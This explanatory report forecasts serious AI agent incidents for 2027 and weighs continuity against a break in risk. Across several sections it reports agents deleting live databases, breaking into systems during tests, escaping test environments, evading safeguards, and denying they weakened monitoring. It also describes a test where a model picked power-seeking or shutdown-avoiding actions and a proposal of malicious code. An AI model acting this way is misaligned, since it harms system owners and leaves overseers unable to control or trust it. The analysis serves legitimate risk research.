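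Agents are also taking on longer tasks. The length of the tasks that coding agents can finish without help doubles roughly every four months, or increases about eightfold a year. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

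A longer task contains more actions, and each action is another chance to fail. If the tasks people gave to agents grew as fast as the agents' abilities, the number of actions would grow 36-fold in a year (4.5 × 8). This high value in the table is probably too high, because people don't always give an agent the longest task it can manage. In Claude Code, for example, most stretches of work are still short.

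### Failures per use and what becomes of them

The ratio of incidents to use fell to 19.6% of its starting level in two years, a yearly factor of √0.196, or 0.44. In WorkBench, a test of simulated office tasks, the share of tasks in which a model caused unintended harm fell from 26% to 2.5% in roughly two years, a yearly factor of about 0.3. But the rate at which ChatGPT encouraged harmful dependency rose about two and a half times from one model to the next, and the high value is based on the assumption that the rate of agent failures could do the same.

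The low and middle values for the last two factors are the same as in the earlier estimate of lasting damage from agents' actions. The guesses for irreversibility are far above 0.8% because serious incidents aren't a random sample of actions. People often hear about an incident because somebody couldn't undo it.

### The estimate for 2027

With the middle values, the forecast is

3.5 × 4.5 × 0.44 × 0.635 = 4.4 serious agent incidents in 2027.

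About 0.44 of these would do irreversible harm, which corresponds to a 36% chance of at least one such incident in the year.

The forecast would be 0.3 serious incidents if every factor took its low value and 531 if every factor took its high value, but the factors are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A common shortcut treats their errors as independent. It squares the logarithm of the ratio between each factor's high and middle values, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Doing this separately for the high and low values gives a range of about 1 to 72 serious incidents, and 0.02 to 11 with irreversible harm.

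The next table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Factor varied | Serious incidents at its low value | At its high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in use | 2.0 | 35 | 18 |
| Change in failures per use | 3.0 | 25 | 8 |
| Share that nobody stops | 1.9 | 6.9 | 4 |
| Chatbot incidents a year | 2.4 | 7.4 | 3 |

Growth in use is the largest source of uncertainty in the number of serious incidents. For irreversible incidents, the largest source is the share of incidents that nobody can undo. Varying that share moves the forecast from 0.04 to 2.2, a factor of about 60. The chatbot record contributes the least uncertainty. Even if the chatbot rate were known exactly, the range for serious incidents would only narrow from 1–72 to about 1.3–69. A published count of agent runs would therefore improve the forecast much more than another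 ten years of data on chatbot incidents.

The formula may count the same protection twice. The chatbot rate already excludes bad advice that readers ignored, and the formula then applies a factor to remove agent failures that supervisors stop. Dropping that factor raises the middle forecast from 4.4 to 6.9.

### A test against 2025 and 2026

A forecaster at the end of 2024 would have known of seven serious chatbot incidents in the 25 months since ChatGPT's release, or 3.4 a year. The table shows what the method would have predicted from that rate for 2025 and 2026. The actual counts for 2026 stop in early December.

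| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, forecast with a constant rate | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Chatbots, forecast with growth in use and fewer failures per use | 6.7 | 13 |
| Chatbots, actual | 6 | 1 |
| Agents, forecast with all the factors | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Agents, actual | 1 | 7 |

For chatbots, the simplest forecast, a constant rate, was the most accurate. It predicts about seven incidents in two years, and there were seven. A forecast that adjusts for growth in use and for fewer failures per use predicts about 20. Serious chatbot incidents evidently didn't rise in proportion to use, probably because many of them came from a developer's decision or update. If the same is true of agents, the growth factor makes the 2027 forecast too high.

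The agent forecast looks better than it deserves to. It predicted about 13 incidents in two years, and eight incidents described in earlier sections arguably meet at least one of the three tests for a serious incident:

- Replit's deletion of a live database, the only one that became public in 2025;
- the outage at Amazon that its agent Kiro caused;
- the cryptocurrency worth about $270,000 that an agent sent to a stranger;
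- the deletion of PocketOS's database;
- the intrusion at Hugging Face;
- the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests;
- the AI Security Institute's test;
- the further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in the fall of 2026.

The last four happened during tests or training. Leaving them out reduces the total to four, well below the forecast, while counting each of OpenAI's 19 published incidents separately raises it to about 25, well above. The forecast for 2025 was too high mainly because few people used agents in 2024, so agents couldn't have matched the chatbot rate that year. The exercise tests the structure of the formula rather than anyone's forecasting ability, because the growth figures and Anthropic's study of tool calls weren't available at the end of 2024.

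The agent incidents of 2026 are also a check on the starting assumption of 3.5 a year. There were seven, or three without the tests. Nobody stopped any of these actions in time, so projecting them forward requires only two factors. Seven incidents become 7 × 4.5 × 0.44 = 14 in 2027, and three become six. Both projections are above the middle forecast from the chatbot record but well within its range.

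The method would not have predicted the kind of incident that occurred. Nothing on the chatbot list resembled hundreds of agents joining an attack on another company, and the worst agent incidents took place in tests, which a forecast limited to deployed products would have excluded. The method would also have treated incidents as separate when they shared a cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the same outside partner built all the tests in which Claude broke into real systems, and the same kind of misconfiguration connected those tests to the internet.

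The forecast would have been somewhat more accurate on severity. Two of the seven chatbot incidents before 2025 involved a death, so a forecaster would have expected about two more at levels 3 and 4 in the following two years. There were four, which would happen by chance about 13% of the time. But a forecaster could not have predicted from a count of incidents that one of them would involve at least nine deaths.

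A test run in June 2026 would also have led to a different conclusion, because the public then knew of only four of the eight agent incidents. The actual counts for 2026 may therefore keep rising after the year ends.

### Predicting the worst from a small test

Past incidents can't reveal a failure so rare that it hasn't happened yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from tests. The researchers, most at Anthropic, wanted to know whether a model that behaved well on 1,000 test queries would still behave well on 100,000.

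An ordinary test records one answer to each query and marks it as good or bad. Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability that a query produces the bad behavior, either by using the probabilities the model gives to particular words or by asking for many answers to the same query. Two queries can both pass an ordinary test even if one produces the bad behavior once in 1,000 tries and the other once in 100. The differences among the worst queries show how quickly the risk grows with the number of queries.

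Call a query's failure probability p. The method converts it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, the relation is approximately a straight line:

Q(n) = c + d × log n.

The researchers estimate the constants c and d from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use. The justification is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a sample follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line.

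Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Between the two, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two-thirds again. One query in 10,000 would then fail at least 4.6% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 13% of the time. A developer would have reason to expect such queries in deployment even after seeing almost no failures in the test.

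Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecasts of the worst query's failure probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 real ones, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were that close. Some forecasts were much further off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler statistical model had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

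The experiment closest to agents used multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given up to 100,000 different system prompts for jobs in sales, medicine and other fields. Under each prompt, it had to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it from being switched off or move its own data elsewhere. When no prompt in the small test made it prefer the bad action, forecasts of how many prompts would do so in the large test were off by a factor of about 11 on average. The simpler forecasting method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that an answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a task.

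The method also assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but they note that attackers adapt and that people use models in new settings as the models improve. For example, Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often in the AI Security Institute's test than in ordinary work inside Anthropic, so a line fitted to its ordinary work would not have predicted its behavior in the test.

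OpenAI's later replays of ChatGPT conversations reduce this problem by testing models on recent real conversations, but they can't detect very rare behavior. Sampling many replies to the most worrying conversations and applying the straight-line relation could extend the forecasts to rarer failures. Jones and colleagues propose a similar method for models already in use. A developer would track the highest failure probability seen so far and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk.

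### The case for continuity

Any extrapolation depends on whether future agents will fail in much the same way as past systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on such continuity. For example, it claims that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Misalignment here means pursuing goals the developers didn't intend.

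The best evidence for continuity is that failures per use have fallen on several measures and that developers have responded to incidents. After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). The AI Security Institute no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Railway now delays deletions, and none of these changes required a new scientific idea.

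Older technologies also became safer this way. Trout and colleagues describe how American insurers and anesthesiologists began pooling confidential malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong. Anesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant operators set up an institute that inspected its members and pooled their incident data, and serious incidents declined sharply. Trout and colleagues estimate that building a system, using it and learning from the results takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars, so agents could improve much faster.

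The speed of that cycle is also the main objection, because agents may be doing tasks eight times as long a year later, whereas lessons from one year of surgery still applied the next. Trout and colleagues themselves conclude that models based on past losses will always lag behind the technology, and they want insurers to rely on new tests of each system instead.

Continuity also requires that agents don't hide their failures. The LessWrong post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticizes today's models but concedes that they don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit to them when asked. If so, the record of agent incidents should be reasonably complete where people ask. But there are exceptions, such as the OpenAI agent that denied having weakened the company's monitoring.

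### The case for a break

Critics of extrapolation expect more capable agents to differ too much from past chatbots for the chatbot record to predict their incident rates. Cotra, who writes about AI risk, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead. Companies report falling failure rates on alignment tests, but part of the decline may come from training that simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

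In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do. The incidents of 2026 support this, since some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months. Users complain when a chatbot insults them, but the owner of a system may not notice that an agent has entered it.

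Supporters of continuity can reply that investigators did find these incidents, mostly in ordinary logs, but nobody can count the incidents that left no trace.

Much of the disagreement is about why the break-ins happened. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that position. If misconfiguration was the only cause, checking the network settings solves the problem, just as restoring an old prompt solved Grok's. But the models also tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. Correct network settings would not have changed that tendency, and it could reappear wherever an agent has legitimate access to the internet.

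Whatever the models want, future incidents could be worse than any on record unless something limits the damage, such as the agents' lack of access to dangerous systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the agents' willingness to ignore instructions and get around safeguards as a precursor to more serious scheming. An agent that deletes files against orders does limited damage on a laptop, but the same behavior could be catastrophic in a military system or a power grid.

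Some harms would also end our ability to learn from mistakes. Trout and colleagues cite experts who warn that losing control of advanced AI could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. Any surviving record will show no such event, however probable it was, so its absence is little comfort. Supporters of continuity can answer that the same is true of every imagined catastrophe, and that a risk without any observable early signs can't guide decisions. But agents have already shown some early signs by escaping their test environments and interfering with monitoring. The dispute is over how far these events are from a catastrophe, which a count of past incidents can't settle.

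### Thickening tails

Insurers have reason to care about both positions, because they collect premiums to cover ordinary losses and a very large loss can bankrupt them. Trout and colleagues, whose report includes contributors from several insurance companies, accept that incidents per use are probably falling. They also see "signs of thickening tails", meaning very large losses are becoming more likely relative to small ones.

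Their evidence is a series of cases, starting with Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By 2026, families were bringing wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions. American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from the year before.

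A few chosen cases can't establish that trend. The death linked to Chai became public in 2023, before the ruling against Air Canada, so severity didn't rise as steadily as the sequence suggests. The largest loss also tends to grow as the number of losses grows. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than x dollars is proportional to 1/x. Ten times as many incidents will then typically produce a largest loss ten times as big, even if the typical incident is no worse than before. To show that each incident has become more likely to cause a large loss, researchers would need the sizes of many losses in each year, and insurers have only begun to collect that data.

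The concern doesn't depend on the trend, however, because three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of business deployments, so one defect could cause thousands of claims at once. When a single event can cost more than all the others together, selling more policies no longer makes an insurer safer, because each new policy may add more to the possible loss than to the premiums that would have to pay for it. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion but almost none above that, where governments would have to step in.

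The 2027 forecast of 4.4 serious incidents may therefore help a company decide how many people it needs to respond to them. But it is nearly useless for estimating the total damage, which will depend mostly on whether one incident is far larger than the rest.

### Low risk because of limited ability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were.

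METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20, 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

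The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

Their reasoning matters for every past rate of agent incidents. Such a rate is the product of two quantities:

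rate of harm = how often agents attempt something harmful × how often an attempt succeeds.

Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one run in 10,000 and succeeds in one attempt in 1,000. It does harm once in 10 million runs, which looks very safe. If a more capable successor makes attempts equally often but succeeds half the time, it does harm once in 20,000 runs. The rate has risen 500-fold although the agent is no more inclined to do harm, and no one could have predicted the increase from the earlier record of harm.

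A low rate may last when the next model arrives if it comes from good alignment training or strong safeguards, but probably not if it comes from limited ability, because developers are working to remove that limit. One limitation that Anthropic's own report lists for its argument is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

It is also unclear how much protection limited ability still provides. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. But METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Five months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to Anthropic's data and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models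 of July 2026 had been low. However, it thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Forecasters should therefore record attempts as well as completed harm. When a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, the maintainer refused it and no damage resulted, so the event would not count toward a rate of harm. But it is better evidence about what a more persuasive agent might do than thousands of runs in which no agent made such an attempt.
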